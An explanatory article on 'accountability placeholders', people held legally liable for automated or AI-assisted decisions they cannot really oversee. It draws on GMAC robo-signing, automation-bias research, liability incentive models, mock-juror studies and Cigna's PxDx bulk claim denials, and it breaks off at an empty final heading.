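# Accountability placeholders: people who are legally liable for AI-assisted decisions but do not really oversee them

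## What an accountability placeholder is and how one comes about

An accountability placeholder is a person who fills an institution's need for someone answerable for a decision but is not engaged enough to oversee it. Many laws and company procedures require a named person at some point, such as a doctor who signs the denial of an insurance claim or an engineer who approves a change to software. As AI systems do more of the work before the signature, that person can remain legally responsible but lose the practical means of exercising that responsibility. The phrase is not an established term, but lawyers and researchers have described parts of the same thing under other names, such as "moral crumple zone" and "liability sponge".

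Accountability placeholders can arise without AI. American mortgage companies created such positions between about 2007 and 2012 using little more than a database and a stack of folders.

### Robo-signing

In many US states, a lender needs a judge's order to take a home whose owner has stopped paying the mortgage. To get the order without a trial, the lender files an affidavit, a sworn written statement of what the borrower owes. The person who swears it must have personal knowledge of the facts, because the judge will rule on the documents alone. When defaults multiplied after 2007, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments, responded to this requirement by employing people whose job was to sign affidavits, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

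One of these employees was Jeffrey Stephan, who led the "document execution" team at GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania. In *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), from a Florida foreclosure case, he estimated that his team of 13 brought him about 10,000 documents a month. He agreed that he did not sign them based on personal knowledge. He said his staff "do not go into the system and verify the information as accurate"; they relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the documents.

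Six months later, a lawyer for a homeowner in Maine questioned Stephan about the routine in more detail. In *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he put the volume at 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, with about 400 new requests arriving each day. For each affidavit, he compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow balance with the company's computer records, looked at the borrower's name and the due date, and then signed. He did not read the other paragraphs or check whether the exhibits were attached, although the affidavit in the Maine case swore that a true copy of the loan note was attached. He did not appear before the notary. He did not know how GMAC ensured that its payment records were accurate. He had received three days of training for the job, and he believed that his routine followed company policy.

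He did look at the figures, so the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* slightly overstates the case in reporting that he never read the paperwork. He estimated that he spent five to ten minutes on each summary-judgment affidavit (used to request a ruling without trial), but 400 documents in an eight-hour day leave an average of 72 seconds each. Many of the documents were deeds and mortgage transfers, so his estimate could be right only if he handled those much faster.

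GMAC's parent company, by then renamed Ally, halted evictions in 23 states. In its defence, the company said it had found a "procedural error" but no factual misstatements, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*. That may well have been true of most of the loans, but the judges had asked for a witness, and Stephan's signature was evidence only for the handful of numbers he had glanced at.

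In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general settled with the five largest mortgage servicers for $25 billion. According to *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012), the announcement by the federal housing department (HUD), $20 billion was to go to relief for borrowers and $5 billion to cash payments, including $1.5 billion for people who had lost their homes. The total was not for robo-signed affidavits alone, because the settlement also covered other violations, including deceptive handling of loan modifications. The servicers also accepted new standards for foreclosure paperwork and an independent monitor who could impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The agreement did not prevent criminal enforcement.

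### Two tests

An accountability placeholder is a person who can be held liable for a decision, by a body such as a court, regulator or licensing board, but who lacks at least one condition of real oversight: information, time, competence, authority, or a reason to use them. Stephan fits this definition because he could be charged with perjury for knowingly swearing to a falsehood, but had neither the time nor the information to know whether most of what he swore was true.

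The first four conditions follow a list by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). In *Humans in the Loop*, they argue that an institution may fairly hold a human responsible for a joint human-machine decision if that human has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make it. The fifth condition is needed because a reviewer can have all four and still gain nothing by using them.

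Any one of the five can fail while the others hold, or nearly hold. Doctors at the US insurer Cigna had medical training and the power to approve a claim, but they lacked time. They reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, as Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* recounts.

In August 2017, the captain of the US destroyer John McCain was running a new, error-prone navigation system in manual mode. He did not know that this mode removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control without realising it. The ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors. Crootof and colleagues write that the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

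The closest example of a competence problem is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots. They had full authority over the aircraft and more than four minutes to act, but one of them pulled the nose up, when recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours supervising automation, and that loss of skill is a leading explanation, though confusing alarms and controls made matters worse.

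Stephan lacked authority in another of his jobs, where he signed mortgage transfers as a vice president of MERS, a company that the industry used to register mortgages. MERS paid him nothing and gave him no other duties, and he had no say in which company received the mortgage. More time with each file would not have given him that authority. An employer can remove the last condition, a reason to check, by counting the files a reviewer closes and ignoring the errors the reviewer finds.

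The tests do not give a sharp threshold, and one person can pass them on one part of a page and fail them on another. Stephan hurriedly checked the loan balance but was a placeholder for the exhibits.

### Neighbouring ideas

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator. Misled by their other readings, the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles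 Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. Yet managers had tolerated clogging in the plant's pipes for weeks without shutting down the reactor. Elish sees the same tendency to blame the nearest human in early coverage of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

Blame does not always fall on the human operator. In the mid-1980s, a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.

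A moral crumple zone forms after something has gone wrong, and Elish says explicitly that she is writing about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. A placeholder is one from the first day in the job. Stephan was already a placeholder while he was signing tens of thousands of documents, before anyone questioned him about it under oath. But he did not work well as a moral crumple zone, because the servicers ended up paying.

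An accountability sink is an arrangement that leaves an injured person with nobody to blame. For example, a clerk may have followed a policy written by people who never saw the case. With an accountability placeholder, someone's name is always on the form, and a complainant may stop looking once they have found it.

Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no human being is truly responsible for it. On one account, given in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021), a responsible person must have a role that carries duties, a causal part in the outcome, and the capacity to answer for it, which includes access to the relevant facts. When nobody meets all three conditions, a court may still hold someone liable, and that person is then a placeholder. A placeholder can also exist without a responsibility gap, because someone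 else may be responsible, such as whoever at GMAC decided how many people would sign how many documents.

In the same chapter, Rubel and colleagues describe agency laundering, which means using a process or system to hide one's own choice. They imagine a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it. To avoid colleagues' anger, the chair gives the question to a committee filled with people who already want the subject gone, then tells the colleagues who lose out that the committee decided. The chair wrongs these colleagues by deceiving them, which stops them from demanding the chair's real reasons. A manager can use a placeholder in the same way. But most placeholders probably come about without such a scheme, when a rule requires a signature and the budget doesn't cover the time needed to read what is being signed.

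### What liability rewards

Three kinds of legal liability recur in these cases. Fault-based liability depends on showing that someone failed to take reasonable care. For example, a surgeon is liable for leaving a sponge in a patient, but usually not for a careful operation that fails. Strict liability applies even when nobody was careless. In many legal systems, a company that sells a defective product must compensate the people it injures, even if the company ran its factory well. Vicarious liability makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in their work. One event can trigger more than one kind of liability. In a story that Rubel and colleagues take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the employer pays for the loss of life and property.

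Fault-based liability gives companies a reason to keep a human involved in decisions. If courts look for the careless person and a doctor was the last to handle the case, the software's developer is less directly involved than the doctor. Crootof and colleagues argue that system designers will therefore want a human involved even if that person cannot effectively change the outcome. They give the example of diagnosis, where a physician who follows an algorithm's mistaken suggestion is currently more likely to be liable than the developer, so developers have reason to build programs that suggest a diagnosis rather than make one. One exception is IDx-DR, which diagnoses eye disease without a physician, and its maker carries malpractice insurance for that reason.

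An employer gains less from this than an outside supplier does, because vicarious liability makes the employer liable for an employee's carelessness. The developer of a diagnostic program, for example, does not employ the doctors who use it, so it is not vicariously liable for their carelessness.

Shifting liability for damages is only one reason to put a human in the loop. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises a health professional can escape review by the US Food and Drug Administration if it lets the professional examine the basis for the advice. Crootof and colleagues point out that the test depends on what the developer intends, not on whether the process needs a human. Involving a human also makes a government decision harder to challenge in court. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged secret algorithmic scores of their work on the ground that nobody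 could check how the algorithm had reached them. A public body can answer that complaint better if an official reviews the score before a dismissal, however cursory the review.

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers who put a human into an automated system rarely say what the human is for. They distinguish nine roles, and one person often holds several at once. Placeholders can arise in whichever of these roles a disengaged person could fill.

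| Role | What the human is there to do | Could a disengaged person fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias, or fit a general result to a particular case | No |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | In appearance, by inventing reasons afterwards |
| Dignitary | Spare people the indignity of judgment by machine | Disputed |
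| Accountability | Bear liability or censure | Yes |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Often |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | Yes |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | In part |

A physician who weighs a program's advice and rejects it when it is wrong is fairly held responsible for the decision. The problem arises when an institution instead appoints someone who can only absorb liability (Elish and a co-author called such a person a "liability sponge") and then tells the public that this person corrects mistakes. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it reassures people about a system without telling them what the human sees or can change.

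### Why people watch machines badly

An employer may appoint a reviewer in good faith and still end up with a placeholder, because people find it hard to check a machine that is usually right. In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She argued that people do both badly, and that automation makes them worse at it.

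Attention is the first thing to fail. Drawing on vigilance experiments published in 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Skill fades more slowly. An operator who no longer controls the process by hand becomes less adept at it and struggles to recall knowledge that is rarely used. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than average. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors would not have.

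Bainbridge's most serious objection would hold even for an operator who never tired. Companies install the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which she called "an impossible task". The computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot follow its steps as they happen and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check the result.

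She wrote about process plants and flight decks, where operators wait for rare alarms. A person reviewing files has something new to look at every few minutes, so the half-hour limit does not carry over directly. Later experiments on attention come closer to that kind of work. File reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Unlike an operator who misses a warning sign because their vigilance has lapsed, a reviewer with automation bias may have read the contrary evidence and given it too little weight, so more time with the file will not necessarily help.

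Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which pairs of humans and AI systems did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and where the AI was the stronger partner, the pair did worse than the AI alone. A pair can do worse than its better member alone even when the human catches some errors. Crootof and colleagues report that in Michigan, 93 per cent of the fraud findings that a state computer system made against unemployment claimants without human involvement were wrong. Human reviewers plainly helped, but 44 per cent of the findings made with their involvement were still wrong.

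### Output grows cheaply and attention does not

Many placeholders begin as real reviewers. A Stanford Law School article explains the change through what it calls the accountability lag. Once an AI system is running, producing one more output costs very little, but a person still needs about as much time to examine each new disputed diagnosis or denied benefit as they needed for the last. If an imaging program lets a hospital take on far more scans, the radiologist has the same formal duty towards each patient but less time for each scan.

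If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do 48 in an eight-hour day. At 400 cases a day, the reviewer has 72 seconds for each, and at 4,000, about seven seconds. The review can become a formality without anyone deciding that it should, and without any change to the job description.

The article proposes measuring how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows as its output grows. A simple version is to ask who would review the additional decisions if use of the system rose a hundredfold. The numbers were much smaller at GMAC, where one person handled 400 documents a day. At Stephan's own estimate of five to ten minutes per affidavit, that work would have kept five to nine people busy full time.

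## Why a person who can be punished may still not check

Jeffrey Stephan swore to exhibits he had not read, even though he risked prosecution for perjury. A simple model can explain why a severe penalty may have little effect on a signer, the person whose approval makes a decision valid.

Suppose the signer cares only about their own costs. A check takes time. It spares the signer a penalty only if the AI has made an error, the check would catch it, and someone would otherwise have traced it back to the signer. The signer therefore checks only if:

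> AI error rate × chance that a check catches the error × chance that someone traces a missed error to the signer × penalty > cost of the check

In practice, signers rarely make this calculation, and many check because they care about the patient or take pride in the work. The model still helps work out which changes make checking more or less attractive.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an AI system gets 2 per cent of its cases wrong, and a check catches 70 per cent of the errors. The signer pays $50,000 for each missed error traced to them, but only 1 per cent are traced. Each check takes $10 worth of the signer's time and saves them an average of $7 (0.02 × 0.7 × 0.01 × $50,000), so they lose an average of $3 by checking.

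For everyone else, the check is well worth doing. If each error does $20,000 of harm, a check prevents 0.02 × 0.7 × $20,000, or $280 of harm on average. The signer has little reason to care about this because so few errors are traced to them. A missed error costs the signer only $500 on average, compared with $20,000 for the victim. Raising the penalty to about $71,500 or tracing 1.5 per cent of missed errors would make the check just worthwhile for the signer. The penalty would have to be $2 million to give the signer as much reason to prevent an error as the victim has.

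Now suppose the AI improves and gets only 0.05 per cent of cases wrong.

| | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 0.05% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | $10 | $10 |
| Average saving to the signer | $7 | $0.18 |
| Average harm prevented | $280 | $7 |

Checking every case now costs more than the harm it prevents, even for society as a whole. But one case in 2,000 still goes wrong and does $20,000 of harm, so some other safeguard is needed. One option is to check only the riskiest cases. If half of the errors fall among the 2 per cent of cases that the system marks as uncertain, 1.25 per cent of those cases are wrong, and each check prevents $175 of harm on average.

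With these numbers, a check is worthwhile for society whenever the AI gets more than about one case in 1,400 wrong, but it is worthwhile for the signer only when the AI gets more than about one in 35 wrong. Between those two rates, a selfish signer will skip checks that ought to happen.

American courts often use a similar calculation, the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the example, skipping the check is negligent at the higher error rate ($10 is less than $280) but not at the lower one. The formula leaves out the chance that an error will be traced, because by the time a judge hears the case, someone has already traced it.

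The formula works poorly when no amount of effort would help the signer catch an error. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns that doctors cannot see. The burden of verifying its output by eye is then effectively infinite. Because the signer has almost no chance of catching an error, a larger penalty gives them almost no extra reason to check.

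### Accepting the answer or solving the problem

A related model treats the reviewer's choice as one between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem independently. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, assume that the person gains a reward γ for a correct final answer, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and bears an effort cost λ for solving the problem. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person would be right with probability P_H, the person accepts the AI's answer when:

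> P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

A rational person who prefers to avoid effort will sometimes accept the AI's answer even though their own would be more likely to be right. This can happen even when they know both probabilities exactly, so better training or clearer explanations from the AI would not fully solve the problem.

The signer's calculation is a special case of this one. In the example, the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, and a signer who checks is right 99.4 per cent of the time. If every missed error cost the signer $50,000, the last term would be tiny and the signer would check. Because only 1 per cent of errors come back to the signer, the expected cost of a missed error is $500, and the last term becomes $10 / $500, or 2 percentage points. That is more than the 1.4 points of accuracy gained by checking, so the signer accepts the AI's answer. Holstein and colleagues propose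 a bonus for correct independent work, which reduced overreliance in their experiment when they aimed it at the right cases.

### Better AI can mean less effort

Both models imply that people will put in less effort as the AI gets better. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had measured the applicants' numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly gave them no AI, a "bad" AI that was about 75 per cent accurate, a "good" AI that was about 85 per cent accurate, or a practically perfect one, and told them roughly how accurate their AI was.

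| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the good one, but the effect on accuracy is much less certain. The two groups' shares of correct interview decisions differed by only one point, which could easily be chance. The bad-AI group did better on a second measure that also counted how confident the recruiters were, but only at the edge of statistical significance. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, so it is not clear that the good AI made anyone lazier than usual, and the bad AI may have made people work harder.

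Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good AI would have scored 85 per cent if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations. He concludes that a firm should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, partly because the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers. He is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. Even with the perfect AI, recruiters rejected about 15 per cent of its recommendations, and nearly every rejection was a mistake.

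The experiment is therefore good evidence that effort depends on how reliable people think the AI is, but weak evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions. It also differs from the worked example, where a check makes the final decision more accurate, because most of these recruiters were less accurate than the tool they were checking.

### The firm sets the workload

So far, we have treated the effort a check takes and its chance of catching an error as fixed. The employer largely determines both by deciding how many cases a reviewer gets and what appears on the screen. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research in which people relied more and more on tools that gave them direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. If a firm buys such a tool for its speed, its reviewers may sign off on more cases per hour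 but catch fewer errors.

If liability stops at the employee, the firm pays for every minute of checking and gains little when a check prevents harm. It might lose customers after a scandal, but it does not pay the victim. The employee usually cannot pay much either. Suppose a missed tumour does $3 million of harm and the employee who signed the report has $50,000. The employee can lose at most one-sixtieth of the harm in damages, so an award above $50,000 would not make them more careful. The American economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it or insure against it. The problem also rules out the $2 million penalty that would have given the signer in the worked example the right incentive.

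Vicarious liability helps because the firm has more money and controls the workload, but it helps little if few victims find out what happened. In the worked example, a firm that pays $20,000 for 1 per cent of missed errors saves only $2.80 per check, even less than the signer saved. Checks save the firm more than they cost once it has to compensate about one victim in 28. That rate may be realistic, because a victim can often sue the firm without knowing which employee handled the file. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* notes that a patient can sue both the physician and the hospital over negligent use of a flawed AI recommendation.

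Vicarious liability is also limited because it applies only if an employee did something wrong. A reviewer given 72 seconds per file may have done as well as anyone could in that time. The victim then has to argue that the firm itself was careless to set that pace. Htin wants courts to accept this argument. Under Htin's proposal, a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own decisions) would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do. The deployer would also have to train reviewers on cases in which the AI fails.

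Contracts can move the cost again through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. If a hospital indemnifies its doctors, they have less financial reason to check, but the hospital has more reason to give them time to do so. This is probably a good trade when the hospital sets the schedule. If a software company instead makes the hospital cover its losses, the company has less reason to reduce the error rate.

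Insurance ensures there is money for the victim. It also weakens the signer's incentive to check, since a doctor with full cover at a flat price loses no money when an error gets through. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by making the customer pay the first part of each claim or by charging less for safer practices. Htin argues that insurers in effect apply the Learned Hand formula in this way, because a firm will adopt a precaution that costs less than it saves in premiums. Insurers also see claims from many firms and can spot patterns that a single firm would miss or hide. But they can give a discount for careful review only if they can distinguish it from quickly clicking to approve.

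### Which kinds of accountability work

People also care about having to explain themselves, even when no money is at stake. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this with simulated flight tasks in the 1990s. The task they used with students shows how strong automation bias can be. In *Automation*, Skitka describes a version in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

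The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still got more of the 100 events right overall than the students without it (89 against 84), so removing the aid would not have been an improvement.

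In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made students accountable for different parts of this kind of task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. So it matters what employers hold people accountable for. If an insurer asks reviewers to justify their speed, that accountability will not make them check.

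Accountability also helped in a smaller experiment, in which 52 undergraduates had to tell friends from enemies, using an aid that was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. According to *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

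The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found no significant effect of airline-style accountability demands on professional pilots in a simulator. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives every day, so the experimenters' demands may not have added much. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise found that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable verified the automation more often and made fewer errors. Both findings are only correlations, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

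If the feeling of responsibility matters, the design of the reviewer's screen may matter too. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose among six actions. For some participants, an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions as unsafe. They could also reject every action, but almost never did. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

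People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt they had understood less and had less influence over the outcome. People with two, four and six actions did not differ from each other in these ways. Having a single action led to better and faster decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI's recommendation was right. Many workplace reviews are much like the single-action condition, with a recommendation, an "approve" button and a way to refuse that few people use. The signer may feel little responsibility even though their legal liability is unchanged.

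### When it is riskier to disagree

A signer who checks the AI's recommendation must still decide whether to overrule it, and some doctors worry that overruling it is the riskier choice. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk when their own judgment differed from an AI's recommendation. One of them also expected that a psychiatrist who simply trusted the AI would be at fault if the patient died by suicide.

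Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the first worry has some basis. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor's decision in a hypothetical ovarian cancer case. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, and a higher rating meant less risk of liability.

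| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Five times the standard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Each row compares doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm. The AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points in both rows, while giving the standard dose instead of the high one raised it by only 0.68. So a doctor who received unusual advice gained no protection by rejecting it and giving the standard dose.

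The effect seems to have weakened since then. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. Among 1,202 American adults, the AI's agreement raised a doctor's rating by only 0.42 points. They also asked 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The physicians rated a doctor who accepted standard advice from the AI at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it got statistically equivalent ratings in every group.

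Radiology provides a more direct test, since AI programs often flag possible abnormalities for a radiologist to confirm. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors, published in *NEJM AI*. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Slightly over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, 50 per cent when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

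An AI's finding leaves evidence that the bleeding was detectable, which a patient's lawyer would otherwise need an expert to prove. In the terms of the worked example, overruling a correct AI makes the error easier to trace.

Liability gives radiologists an incentive to act on any suspicion of disease, whether it comes from the AI or from themselves. They therefore have a reason to follow the AI when it flags disease, but not necessarily when it reports a clear scan. If the AI reports a clear scan but the radiologist suspects a bleed, ordering another test carries little risk of a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis. Agreeing with the AI offers only partial protection, since half of the mock jurors still found against the radiologist.

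When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling mock jurors how often its "clear" results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. A later experiment in Nature Health found that 75 per cent of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, but only 53 per cent faulted one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. A hospital that saves money by allowing only one reading may therefore be increasing its radiologists' legal risk.

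These studies measure what jurors think after a patient has been harmed, not how often doctors defer to an AI or how often its advice prevents harm. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, although both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind. There is therefore good evidence in medicine that disagreeing with an AI can be legally riskier, but the evidence that doctors defer for that reason comes mostly from what they say in interviews. Real cases may soon provide better evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

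### The case for holding individuals liable

Individual liability has advantages. The signer is often the last person who can stop a bad decision, and sometimes the only one who has met the patient or read the file. A doctor cannot treat the loss of a medical licence as a cost of doing business, the way a company can treat damages. Penalties such as disqualification and prison also partly solve the judgment-proof problem, because they can deter people who have no money to pay damages.

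Individual liability looks weak in the worked example mainly because so few errors are traced to the signer. An employer or regulator can trace more of them through audits. If auditors re-examined 5 per cent of files and found every missed error in them, a check would save the signer $35 on average instead of $7, at the same $50,000 penalty. Audits may be unnecessary where an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes, as in a lawsuit, which helps explain why judges can sanction lawyers over citations that an AI invented.

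Auditors can also look for files that the signer did not check, rather than errors that the signer missed. If they examine 5 per cent of files and fine the signer $1,000 for each unchecked one, skipping a $10 check leads to an average fine of $50. This works however rare the AI's errors are, and it does not punish a careful person who overlooks something. But it is hard to prove that a check took place, because a record that someone opened a file for ten minutes does not prove that they read it.

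Personal liability can also put pressure on the employer. A signer who might lose their licence has a reason to refuse 400 files a day, or to demand higher pay for the risk, and either response makes careless review more expensive for the firm. But signers can apply this pressure only if they understand the risk and are hard to replace. A specialist doctor may have that bargaining power, but a clerk whom the firm can replace within a week probably does not.

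## Cigna's doctors and bulk denials of insurance claims

The American health insurer Cigna employs licensed doctors, called medical directors, to review claims for payment. Many states require such a review before an insurer can refuse to pay on medical grounds. In March 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors were using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to reject claims in bulk without opening patients' files.

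### How PxDx worked

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, developed the system with a team at Cigna after the company hired him in 2010 to find savings. Normally, a nurse screened a doubtful claim and then a medical director reviewed it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars, as much as many of the tests themselves, so it was cheaper to pay the smaller bills.

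Muney's team listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses for which Cigna would accept each one. When a claim came in after treatment, software checked its procedure and diagnosis codes against the list. Cigna automatically paid claims that matched, and the software marked the rest for denial and sent them in batches to a medical director. The director approved each batch with an electronic signature, and each patient received a letter, signed by that doctor, refusing payment on the grounds that the treatment was not "medically necessary".

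Former employees said the directors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these letters after a $350 blood test confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

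In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and they added it. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have cost more than each denial saved, so without PxDx, Cigna would realistically have gone on paying. The duty to have a doctor review each denial had protected patients partly by making small denials too expensive, and PxDx removed most of that expense while keeping the doctor's signature.

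Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In the incentive model, this means that very few errors would have consequences for the doctor who signed the denial.

### Seconds per claim

According to internal records that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month and 121,000 in the first two months of 2022. The table compares the reported pace with a five-minute review, which is an illustration, not a legal standard.

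| | Denials in two months | Time at 1.2 seconds each | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Cigna medical directors | 300,000 | 100 hours | 25,000 hours |
| The director who signed van Terheyden's letter | 121,000 | 40 hours | about 10,100 hours |

A doctor who works 40 hours a week has about 320 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 78 doctors working full time on nothing else to give every denied claim five minutes. The one director would have needed about 31 colleagues.

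Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, but they did not offer another figure. The number of denials still limits how long a doctor could have spent on each one. A doctor who worked full time for two months on nothing but 121,000 claims would have 9.5 seconds for each. At one minute per claim, the same work would take about 2,000 hours, or a year.

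This calculation depends on what the spreadsheet's figures represent. Former Cigna doctors said they were total denials, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them. The spreadsheet also listed more than 80,000 cases for a second director and more than 63,000 for a third, both over two months. If all these figures cover the same period, three people signed most of the 300,000 denials.

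Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard of how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Cigna also measured how often they stopped a wrong denial.

### Cigna's account of the system

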